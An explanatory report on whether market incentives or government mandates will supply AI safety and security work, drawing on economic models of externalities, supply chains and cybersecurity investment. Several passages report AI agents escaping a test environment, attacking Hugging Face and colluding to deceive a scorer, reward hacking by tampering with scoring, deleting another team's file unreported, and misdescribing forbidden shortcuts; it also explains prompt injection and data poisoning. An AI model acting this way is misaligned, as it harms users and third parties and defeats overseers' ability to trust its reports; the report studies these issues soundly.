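# Market incentives and government mandates in the supply of AI safety and security work

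## What safety and security work is, and who might pay for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm when they malfunction or when people misuse or steal them. Preventing this takes skilled staff, computing power and time. Much of the burden falls on frontier developers, the companies that build models among the most capable of the day, because they train those models and decide when to release them.

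Money for AI safety and security work can come from several sources. Customers pay if they accept a higher price for a safer product. Investors pay when a developer spends on safety before it earns any return. Insurers, philanthropic donors and governments can also contribute. A law can require a developer to spend whether or not it expects to profit. Much of the debate over AI policy concerns which of these sources will produce enough work, and whether that work will be what matters most.

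### Safety work and security work

Safety work is the research, testing and safeguards meant to stop an AI system from causing harm through error, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. In red-teaming, for example, testers act as attackers before a release and look for inputs that make the model behave dangerously. Another example is extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon.

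Security work protects AI systems, their weights and the computers around them from theft, tampering and attack. The weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so security work includes keeping intruders and disloyal staff away from them. It also includes screening training data for poisoned examples, which attackers plant to make the finished model misbehave.

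*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by whether harm is intended, and illustrates the difference with an example from computer networks. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect errors caused by noise on the line. A checksum doesn't protect against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Detecting forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. Because accidents and attacks call for different tools, a system can do well against one and badly against the other. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system may guard its data well but give biased results.

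By this definition, a person who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code has caused a security failure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, instead count malicious misuse under safety and keep "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. This wider sense of safety is more useful for asking who pays, because a developer that stops its model from helping a fraudster protects people who may never buy anything from it. The same is often true of preventing malfunctions.

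### Why a market might supply too little

In an idealised market, a company adds precautions until the next one would cost as much as the harm it prevents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses this as a benchmark and lists reasons real companies miss it. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells insurance for AI risks.) Several of those reasons rest on standard economic ideas.

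An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to consider it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, where the distress falls on the person depicted rather than on the seller or the user. Externalities can also lead developers to skip worthwhile safety work. Suppose, with invented figures, that extra testing would cost a developer $5 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm, of which only $2 million would fall on its own customers. The test would leave society $15 million better off, but a developer that answers only to its customers would gain at most $2 million from it, and so would skip it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to catastrophic risk, whose costs firms leave out of their decisions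 about what to build and release, while they keep the gains from frontier development.

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, is an example. Once a laboratory publishes a technique, every rival can use it, though the laboratory paid the whole cost. Keeping the technique secret would deprive everyone else of most of the benefit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that interpretability deserves direct funding as public infrastructure. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at nearly all mental tasks.) *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea internationally, where governments as well as companies are tempted to let others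 pay.

Information asymmetry means that a seller knows more than the buyer about how safe or secure a product is. AI developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily find it out. According to Bengio and colleagues, a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so most researchers cannot afford to replicate one independently.

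In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to describe what happens in a market where buyers cannot judge quality. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer only an average price, owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, and the quality of the cars on sale falls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, because a business that deals with another firm's agent cannot observe whether the firm governs it well. Audits and certificates help because they are expensive to fake. Where the externality is also large, however, the paper argues that disclosure alone will not restore the incentive and liability rules must, since customers who learn from a certificate that a product endangers other people still have no financial reason to care.

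### Who gets hurt, and how badly

Trout sorts accidents by victim and scale. A product accident harms the customer who bought or used the product, while a non-product accident harms a third party who did neither. A large accident is a sudden, infrequent event that does more than $100 million of damage. The table gives Trout's AI example for each combination.

| | Harm to customers (product accident) | Harm to third parties (non-product accident) |
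|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer takes faulty advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces a third party's copyrighted material |
| **Large and rare** | A firm uses another company's AI coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone catches it and shuts it down |

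Large accidents in the left column tend to belong in the right column too. When the coding agent brings down the platform, it harms the firm that bought the agent, but also the people who depend on the platform, who bought nothing from the agent's developer. The matrix covers only accidents, since nobody can insure themselves against the consequences of their own deliberate attacks, but the distinction between victims also applies to security work. A bank whose records leak through a chatbot is a customer and can complain to its supplier, while someone whom a criminal defrauds with a stolen model is a stranger to the developer.

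Markets should do more to prevent harm to customers than harm to strangers, because customers can pay less or refuse to buy. If all of the $20 million of expected harm in the invented example fell on customers, and they understood this, they would pay up to $20 million less for the untested model. The developer would then run the $5 million test without prompting from a court, because safety would be part of the quality customers pay for. Trout applies this reasoning to hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to present fabricated claims as fact. Unreliable answers slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a substantial advantage over its rivals.

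All this assumes that customers can see what they are buying. In the economic models that Trout reviews, care generally falls further below the efficient level the less customers can see. A firm's reputation can partly compensate for this, but less so as competition increases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that market forces also depend on whether people can trace harm to a product. When a vehicle fails, people can trace the crash to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harms from social media feeds are so hard to attribute that even the research remains contested, and they argue that market forces fell short there. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

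The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites findings that heavier liability sometimes did little or nothing for product safety. This could be because customers were already disciplining manufacturers or because courts were bad at it, and the findings alone are weak evidence for either explanation.

Third parties, such as the owner of a server that a runaway model breaks into, cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere as customers can, so a court or regulator has to give the developer a reason to protect them. The market incentive is weaker still for rare harms, because the developer has to pay for precautions now, and precautions against an event that may never happen give it no reliable advantage over competitors. Economic theory therefore gives the least reason to trust the market to prevent rare harms to third parties (the bottom right cell of the table).

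### Rules and promises

Governments can act on these incentives before harm occurs, through standards and inspections, or afterward, through liability. A standard specifies what tests developers should run or what level of risk they should stay below, and inspectors check compliance even if nothing has gone wrong. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, and the prospect of paying is supposed to encourage care in advance.

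To set standards, officials need to know which precautions work, but evidence about new AI risks emerges slowly while the models improve from month to month. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows the system best, but the victim has to show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for an AI system may be spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the user.

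Some safety and security work is required by law, and some is voluntary. A mandate is a legal duty with a penalty for breach, while a company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks mainly its reputation. The same activity, such as testing a model, can fall under either. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most such initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is also voluntary. Hadfield and Freedman observe in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that voluntary standards bind those who opt in.

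### Three views

Some writers expect commercial incentives to supply most of the work. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* and the discussion beneath it, Tabarrok (2024) argues that firms take future costs into account better than governments do, because an asset's price today reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer has reason not to exhaust the soil, since that would lower the farm's sale value, whereas a politician near the end of a final term has nothing comparable to sell. Few people hold this view without reservation. Tabarrok grants that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that organisations give AI consequential tasks only after it has behaved well in lesser ones, but they also support some regulation. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want insurance,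 auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence to work alongside regulation.

Others think the market will leave the most important safety and security work undone, so the law must require it. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told Tabarrok that regulation often goes wrong but that unregulated development of AGI would go even worse. At a minimum, he wants companies to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish their reasoning for any claims about those systems' goals and limits. A commenter on *Want to win the AGI race?* distinguishes the safety problems a company must solve to sell its product from others, often more speculative, that the market gives it no reason to solve. *AI companies are just companies*, a Financial Times column, says that profit and the common good usually coincide, but predicts that companies will choose profit whenever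 it conflicts with their principles. Trout, who advocates compulsory insurance against catastrophes, partly shares this view that the law must step in.

The third view is that private bodies should do the work of oversight and that the law should recognise their role. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea of "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark in 2023, and Dean Ball published a framework for private governance of frontier AI in 2025. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman describe one version in an essay published by Fathom, the organisation Freedman heads. The government decides which outcomes matter, such as child safety or the risk of biological weapons. Independent verification organisations compete for licences to check those outcomes, and they design and run the tests themselves. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, courts would presume that developers who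 submit to such checks had taken reasonable care, unless the other side in a lawsuit showed otherwise. The state could withdraw a verifier's licence if the verifier's plan proved misleading, if it lost its independence or if its methods fell behind the technology.

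## What customers pay for

Many of the faults that make an AI system unsafe also make it hard to sell. A business will not leave an agent alone with its customer records if the agent sometimes ignores instructions, invents facts or deletes files it should have kept. Those who trust the market to supply safety work argue that developers earn more when customers hand over longer and more valuable tasks, which customers will do only if they expect the agent to behave well unsupervised. Sales then fund the research, and no official has to work out in advance which precautions are worth taking. The incentive should also strengthen as the technology improves, because a more capable agent can do its owner more damage.

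### Human feedback

The best historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's outputs and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, which they tested on simulated robots and video games. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula.

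Five years later, the method proved to be worth a great deal of money. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue a piece of text. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made up facts about half as often on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. OpenAI used a similar method to build ChatGPT, which it released later in 2022.

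Two details weaken the example. OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to sell when the 2017 work appeared, so customers paid for the spread of RLHF but not for its beginnings. And when a user explicitly asked for toxic text, Ouyang and colleagues' models produced more toxic text than the original GPT-3. Training had made them better at doing what the user wanted, which protects a well-meaning user but can endanger other people when the user means harm. A developer that teaches its model to refuse such requests needs a reason beyond pleasing the user, such as fear of scandal.

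### Security sold as a product

Businesses also buy protection separately from the models. One threat they worry about is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to read and obey. The business that runs the agent may lose data or money, so it has a direct reason to pay for a defence.

Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*, a page from a start-up founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, advertises automated attacks that look for weaknesses, continuous red-teaming, and software that watches AI systems as they run. The company draws on a network of more than 23,000 people who try to break models. Its customers include frontier developers as well as the businesses that use their models. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, it has raised $40 million from investors and built its detection tools into two AI gateways,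 Bifrost and TrueFoundry. (A gateway is software through which a company routes its staff's and programs' requests to AI models.)

Established technology companies have been buying firms of this kind. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose tools test AI applications for security flaws. These deals suggest that the buyers expect businesses to pay for AI security, and they were willing to spend money on that expectation. The deals don't show how much the products sell now, and vendors' claims about their own popularity are advertising. The products mainly prevent harm to the businesses that buy them, and economic theory gives the most reason to expect a working market in such cases.

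### Who in the supply chain pays

A business that buys access to a model can also train it to be safer, so the developer and its customers may divide the safety work between them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) calculates how much safety work an industry would do if every company in it cared only about profit. The paper assumes that one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs, but it occasionally gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. In the basic version, the agencies bear all the losses from accidents, and the provider's reputation is unharmed.

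The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer, for instance by collecting data for safety training.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add on its own account.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to produce, and the more they produce in total, the lower their prices.

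Tsoy measures safety investment by the number of data points used in safety training. An agency's own data fit its business and count in full. The provider's data are more general, so *n* of the provider's points count only as *n*^ρ of the agency's own, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's points do as much for an agency as 100 of its own. Accidents become rarer as the total grows, but each new point helps less than the one before.

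An agency adds data until the next point would cost as much as it saves. It reaches that point when the total, including the provider's contribution, is

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The symbols have these meanings:

- β is how quickly accidents decline as safety data accumulate.
- b is the accident penalty, meaning the avoidable cost of accidents per unit of output before anyone adds safety training.
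- A is how much an agency's profit falls when its cost per unit rises.
- λ is what one more data point costs the agency.

If the provider has already supplied k_m or more, the agency adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference.

Under the formula, investment grows more slowly than the harm at stake. When β is 1, k_m is the square root of bA/λ. If bA/λ is 10,000, agencies want 100 points. If accidents become four times as costly, bA/λ rises to 40,000 but k_m only doubles, to 200. Agencies stop there because doubling the data cuts the value of the next point to a quarter, which exactly offsets the higher cost of accidents. Accidents are then half as frequent but four times as costly, so the agency's expected loss on each booking doubles. An agency's own spending can rise faster than the total. If the provider supplied the equivalent of 60 points throughout, the agency's contribution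 would rise from 40 points to 140.

Competition among the agencies tends to push their investment above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take bookings from its rivals. The agency gains from those bookings, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because they only move from one company to another. If the agencies could agree on a common level of safety, they would choose a lower one. The gap depends on how many agencies there are and how readily customers switch between them. With five agencies, β at 1 and substitutability halfway between unrelated and identical products, Tsoy's formulas give a k_m about one and a half times the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

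But adding competitors can make chatbots less safe, because each agency then sells less and has fewer bookings over which to recover the cost of safety training. In the same example, k_m falls by about a fifth when there are ten agencies instead of five. Firms in a crowded market can therefore spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits and still produce less safety than they would in a market with fewer firms.

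The provider's incentives differ because it benefits from safety only through the fees it can charge. Suppose, again with invented figures, that some safety work would cost the provider $6 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies. If the provider can bargain for only half of that $10 million benefit, it would collect $5 million and so would not do the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the full cost, but each negotiates alone and only after the provider has decided, so nobody offers to pay it. Having more customers strengthens the provider's incentive, because one round of training improves the model for all of them. With enough customers, the provider may do so much safety work that the agencies add none of their own.

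Underinvestment by the provider does not always make the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies top up its work, the chatbots reach k_m regardless, but inefficiently, because every agency pays for training that the provider could have done once. The chatbots end up less safe when it would have been worthwhile for the provider to go beyond k_m.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. Accidents in the model grow in proportion to use and shrink smoothly as training data accumulate, which may describe bad legal advice but not a single disaster. Harm to other people affects investment only if it damages the companies' reputations or brings penalties. Tsoy derives the results mathematically and does not test them against data on what companies spend. Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards would raise investment, though strict ones would cut profits. The model does support the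 limited claim that ordinary competition can give businesses a strong reason to prevent frequent accidents for which their customers blame them.

### Four kinds of customer

How much safety the market demands also depends on who the customers are. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) compares four ways AI companies can earn money from AI: selling it to businesses, selling it to consumers, selling it to governments, and using it themselves. Gertz and Kilcrease wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, after dozens of confidential interviews with people in industry, government and civil society.

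Established businesses are cautious buyers. They have regulatory duties, and their IT and cybersecurity departments watch how staff use new tools. A company that runs critical infrastructure would harm its reputation, and might be sued, if an AI system disrupted a vital service. Gertz and Kilcrease therefore expect businesses to demand more safety than individuals do, and see a chance of a "race to the top" in which developers compete to show that their models are reliable. People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest market for AI. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from them, and OpenAI projected that they would supply around 40% of its revenue by 2030.

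A cautious business can also decide not to buy. Gertz and Kilcrease reported in May 2026 that only 18% of US businesses used AI for any function, according to Census Bureau surveys, and that some legal and security teams allowed it only for low-risk tasks. Such caution gives developers a motive to reassure businesses, but it also limits how much revenue the demand for safety can generate.

Companies earn money from consumers through advertising, small subscriptions, shopping commissions and the sale of data, which reward them for attracting many users and holding their attention. Gertz and Kilcrease expect these customers to demand less safety. A person may worry about criminals stealing their own details without caring whether the product makes cyberattacks on everyone else easier. Consumers of earlier online services have also shown little interest in how companies use their data or in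 the terms and conditions.

Governments should be the most demanding customers for reliability, especially in military work, where an error can kill. They also have more reason than any other buyer to consider the harm a catastrophe would do, because they are responsible for the people it would hurt. But a government can use AI for surveillance or force in ways a private customer cannot, and it may press a developer to remove safeguards that restrict such uses. The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic concerns limits of this kind. A government may therefore demand a system that is dependable but not safe for the public.

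A company that uses a model only internally has no outside customers to satisfy. Developers already use their models to write the code for the next ones, and a company could keep a strong model private and use it to target advertisements, trade shares or design drugs. Gertz and Kilcrease note that such a company may see less need for safeguards, since it does not expect the public to have access. Keeping the model private reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but outsiders also know less about what it can do, and a model built for private use may later leak.

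Harm can start inside an AI developer, as an incident described in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, shows. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The incident resembles, on a smaller scale, Trout's hypothetical example of a model that commits cybercrimes while still in testing. The harm came from a test, not from a product Hugging Face had chosen to use, so Hugging Face had no purchase to cancel in response.

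Gertz and Kilcrease leave open which of these markets will dominate, and most large developers serve several at once. Sales to businesses offer the best prospect for safety, because some of the safety work done for banks and hospitals may also benefit everyone else who uses the same model. Gertz and Kilcrease call this spillover imperfect. It is likely to be weakest for risks that banks and hospitals have no reason to ask about.

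### What buyers can see

Customers can reward safety only if they can tell which models are safer. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a new model and the tests it has undergone, but Gertz and Kilcrease argue that these do little to help a business choose between applications. Each developer uses its own format and appears to write for other AI developers. Independent evaluators such as METR write mainly for researchers. As a result, a business may buy a riskier system than it wanted, or buy none at all.

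Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, to try to fill the gap with public tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats instead of doing its task properly, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that it ran each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

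The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

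The results offer some support for the view that the market rewards safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both count on business customers for much of their growth, made the seven models that cheated least. But the two companies may also have better researchers or spend more on safety for reasons unrelated to their customers, and a single set of tests cannot separate these causes. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate, although it relied more on consumers than Anthropic did.

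The spread is wide enough to matter to a buyer. A business that relied on a developer's general reputation could end up with a much worse agent than it expected, since Google made both the model at 62.8% and one at 8.0%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences deserve less weight. Gray Swan's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which excludes the scores of both GPT-6.2 models but comes close to that of Gemini 4 Neon.

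A buyer also has to know which danger to ask about. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, so a company whose agents read emails from strangers might reasonably rank the developers differently. Other benchmarks on the tracker measure how easily an attacker can get help with chemical or biological weapons. Single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. The difference could matter greatly to the public, but a business that wants an agent to process invoices gains nothing directly by paying for the model with the lower rate.

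Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether it will change what businesses buy.

Buyers cannot rely on an agent's own account of how it behaved. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported on a series of cybersecurity tasks that the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, gave to five frontier models. All five took forbidden shortcuts, and when the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Specialists with full records can also miss cheating. The institute used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed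 some cases. Most customers lack both the records and the staff to check this closely.

Customers do notice some failures. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from users' public posts. An AI classifier sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the incidents. About 17% involve destructive actions, such as deleting something the user needed, while 1.2% involve tampering with tests and 0.4% involve backdoors (secret ways into a system). Agents may rarely plant backdoors, or users may rarely find them, and we can't tell which from user reports. Either way, a market that depends on complaints will put more pressure on developers to fix the failures people can see.

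### When the cheaper model wins

A buyer who sees a risk may still decide that avoiding it costs too much. Gertz and Kilcrease leave open how much of the market will go to cheap, "good enough" models and how much to models whose weights anyone can download. They see considerable demand for downloadable models and warn against leaving that market to Chinese competitors. Anyone with enough technical skill can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model.

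A business that cares about security may still choose a downloadable model. It can run the model on its own computers, which keeps sensitive data away from outside suppliers, and Gertz and Kilcrease count such control among the things large businesses want. The business may also have judged correctly that the risk to itself is small. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that dependence on a rival country's technology could give that country economic leverage, but this would harm the whole nation, and a single company has little reason to consider it when comparing suppliers.

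Cheaper models may, however, behave less reliably. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Gray Swan's results, lists models with downloadable weights from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia among the worst for cheating. Two closed models did even worse, so a buyer cannot assume that paying for a closed model gets better behaviour. Tsoy's analysis suggests that a firm building on free weights generally ends up with less safety training in total, because no provider earns fees that would repay further work on the model, and the firm has to supply whatever is missing.

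Cheap alternatives also limit what a careful developer can charge. Gertz and Kilcrease observe that a freely available model with comparable performance usually appears within a few months of a leading model's release. A developer can still charge extra for safety that customers value and can verify, but it has less profit to spend on safety work that customers don't notice. Gertz and Kilcrease want the government to assess the security risks of Chinese models in the American market, limit Chinese firms' access where the risks justify it, and help researchers and companies develop safe American models with downloadable weights.

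## Why firms spend too little on security, in theory and in the record of cybersecurity

Economists have studied company spending on computer security for about 25 years, and they can test their theories against thousands of recorded breaches and many state laws. AI has no comparable record yet. People who doubt that the market will make AI safe often point to cybersecurity, where companies have had decades to respond to their customers and criminals still steal card numbers by the tens of millions. But breaches alone do not prove that firms spend too little, because even a firm that counted every cost would choose less than perfect security.

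### How much a firm should spend for its own sake

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, supplied the standard model. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that has one set of data to protect, such as its customer records, and must decide how much more to spend on it. The model has these quantities:

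- v is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more.
- L is what a breach would cost the firm.
- z is the extra amount the firm spends on security.
- α and β describe how well the money works. The higher they are, the faster the risk falls.

In one of the model's two standard cases, spending z cuts the probability of a breach from v to v/(αz+1)^β. The firm wants the lowest possible total of spending and expected loss, which is z + vL/(αz+1)^β. It reaches that point when the last dollar it spends prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

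z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

If αβvL is below 1, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the firm does best by spending nothing extra.

Suppose, with invented figures, that β is 1, v is 0.5 and α is one per $10 million. The first $10 million halves the risk, and a total of $90 million cuts it to a tenth of its original level. If a breach would cost the firm $1 billion, its expected loss is $500 million before it spends anything. Under the formula, the firm should spend about $61 million, which leaves a breach risk of about 7%. It could reduce the risk further, but each additional dollar would save it less than a dollar.

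That $61 million is only 12% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that in both standard cases the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. For the formula above, the ceiling is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows. Firms stop so early because the first precautions provide most of the risk reduction. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain account of the model, reports that mathematicians later extended the 37% rule to a large range of other cases, and that two researchers found exceptions. An exception could arise if small sums achieve nothing and only one large outlay fixes the vulnerability, because a firm may then sensibly spend almost its whole expected loss.

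It is not always worth spending the most on the data most at risk. In the paper's example, a company spends $4 million on data worth $100 million when the chance of a breach is 60%, but only $3 million when it is 80%. The example assumes that spending lowers the risk faster where defences are weaker, so at 80% the company runs out of worthwhile precautions after spending less.

So far L has covered only the firm's own losses. If the same breach would do $10 billion of harm in total, $9 billion of it to other people, the formula gives spending of about $214 million and a remaining risk of about 2%. The table compares the two levels of spending.

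| Spending | Remaining breach risk | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $61 million | 7.1% | $131 million | $768 million |
| $214 million | 2.2% | $236 million | $437 million |

Both cost columns include the spending itself. The higher level of spending would save society about $330 million but leave the firm about $105 million worse off, so a profit-maximising firm will not choose it.

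*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, adds such outside losses to the model. L becomes the sum of the private loss and the loss to others, and the 37% ceiling applies to that total. In the example, the ceiling rises tenfold, from $184 million to $1.84 billion, while the best amount to spend rises only about three and a half times. The ceiling is therefore little help to a regulator deciding how much spending to require. The regulator would have to know α and β, which describe how well security spending works.

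### When one firm's safety depends on another's

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm controls its own risk. An airline controls only part of its risk, because it can inspect every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a careless carrier. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) use the airline case to ask when firms will protect themselves if others may not.

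Kunreuther and Heal model two identical firms, each of which can buy protection at cost c. An unprotected firm has a probability p of suffering a loss L that begins on its own premises, and a probability q of passing a loss to the other firm, whether or not the other is protected. They assume that a second loss adds nothing to the first, since a plane, for example, can be destroyed only once.

If the other firm invests, protection removes the whole risk, so it is worth buying when c is below pL. If the other firm doesn't invest, protection is worth less, because with probability q the loss would have arrived from next door anyway. The firm then invests only when c is below p(1−q)L. With p and q both 0.2, L at 100 and c at 18, the two thresholds are 20 and 16, and the cost of protection lies between them. Each firm's expected costs are:

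| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm invests** | 18 | 38 |
| **The firm does not invest** | 20 | 36 |

Each firm saves 2 by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is investing or not. Both investing and neither investing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. But each firm pays 18 if both invest, and expects to lose 36 if neither does.

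In this case a credible promise may be enough, because each firm wants to invest once it believes the other will, even without the threat of punishment. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could get airlines to invest, for instance if its members refused transferred bags from airlines that did not screen them. A small fine would also work, since any fine above 2 makes investing the better choice whatever the other firm does.

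Promises to invest can fail when protection costs a little more. If c is 25, both firms would be better off if both invested (25 each instead of 36), but a firm that trusts the other to invest can save 5 by not investing. The agreement then fails unless breaking it costs more than 5. Disagreements over whether voluntary standards can work are therefore partly about costs, which differ from one precaution to the next.

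The problem gets worse as a computer network grows, because a virus can spread from one machine to all the others. A bomb in a transferred bag, by contrast, can destroy only one plane, so each airline becomes less likely to receive it as the number of airlines grows. With the same p, q and L, and nobody else protected, the most a computer's owner would pay for protection falls from 16 in a network of two to about 8 in a network of five and less than 3 in a network of ten. If everyone else were protected, the owner would pay up to 20.

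When some firms commit to investing in security, the others can sometimes gain a reason to invest too. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, study the smallest group whose decision to invest makes investing worthwhile for everybody else, and show that getting this group to invest is also the cheapest way to get everyone to invest. In the ten-computer example, if protection cost 10, at least six owners would have to commit to it before the other four had a reason to follow. A government or trade association that knew these numbers could concentrate on persuading or subsidising six owners.

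### Who suffers when security fails

Researchers studying real systems often found that the people in charge of security were not the ones who bore the losses when it failed. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. In their first example, American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal or show that the customer was cheating, while British banks generally got away with insisting that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, the weaker motive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they grew careless.

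The British banks had the larger budgets but lacked a reason to spend the money well. This suggests that underspending is not the only cause of poor security, although a comparison of two countries cannot rule out other explanations. A rule that sets a minimum security budget could likewise make firms spend more without giving them a reason to spend it well.

Medical records show a similar mismatch. Hospital directors and insurers choose the systems that hold them, and they care more about costs and account management than about patients' privacy. Moore and Anderson (2011) add that banks urge customers to move online because this saves money on branches, even though some of the resulting fraud falls on the customers. Home computer users also had weak incentives to pay for security. Around 2000, as the economist Hal Varian observed, a typical virus used the infected machine to attack the website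 of a company such as Microsoft. A person might pay $20 to save their own hard disk but not to protect Microsoft.

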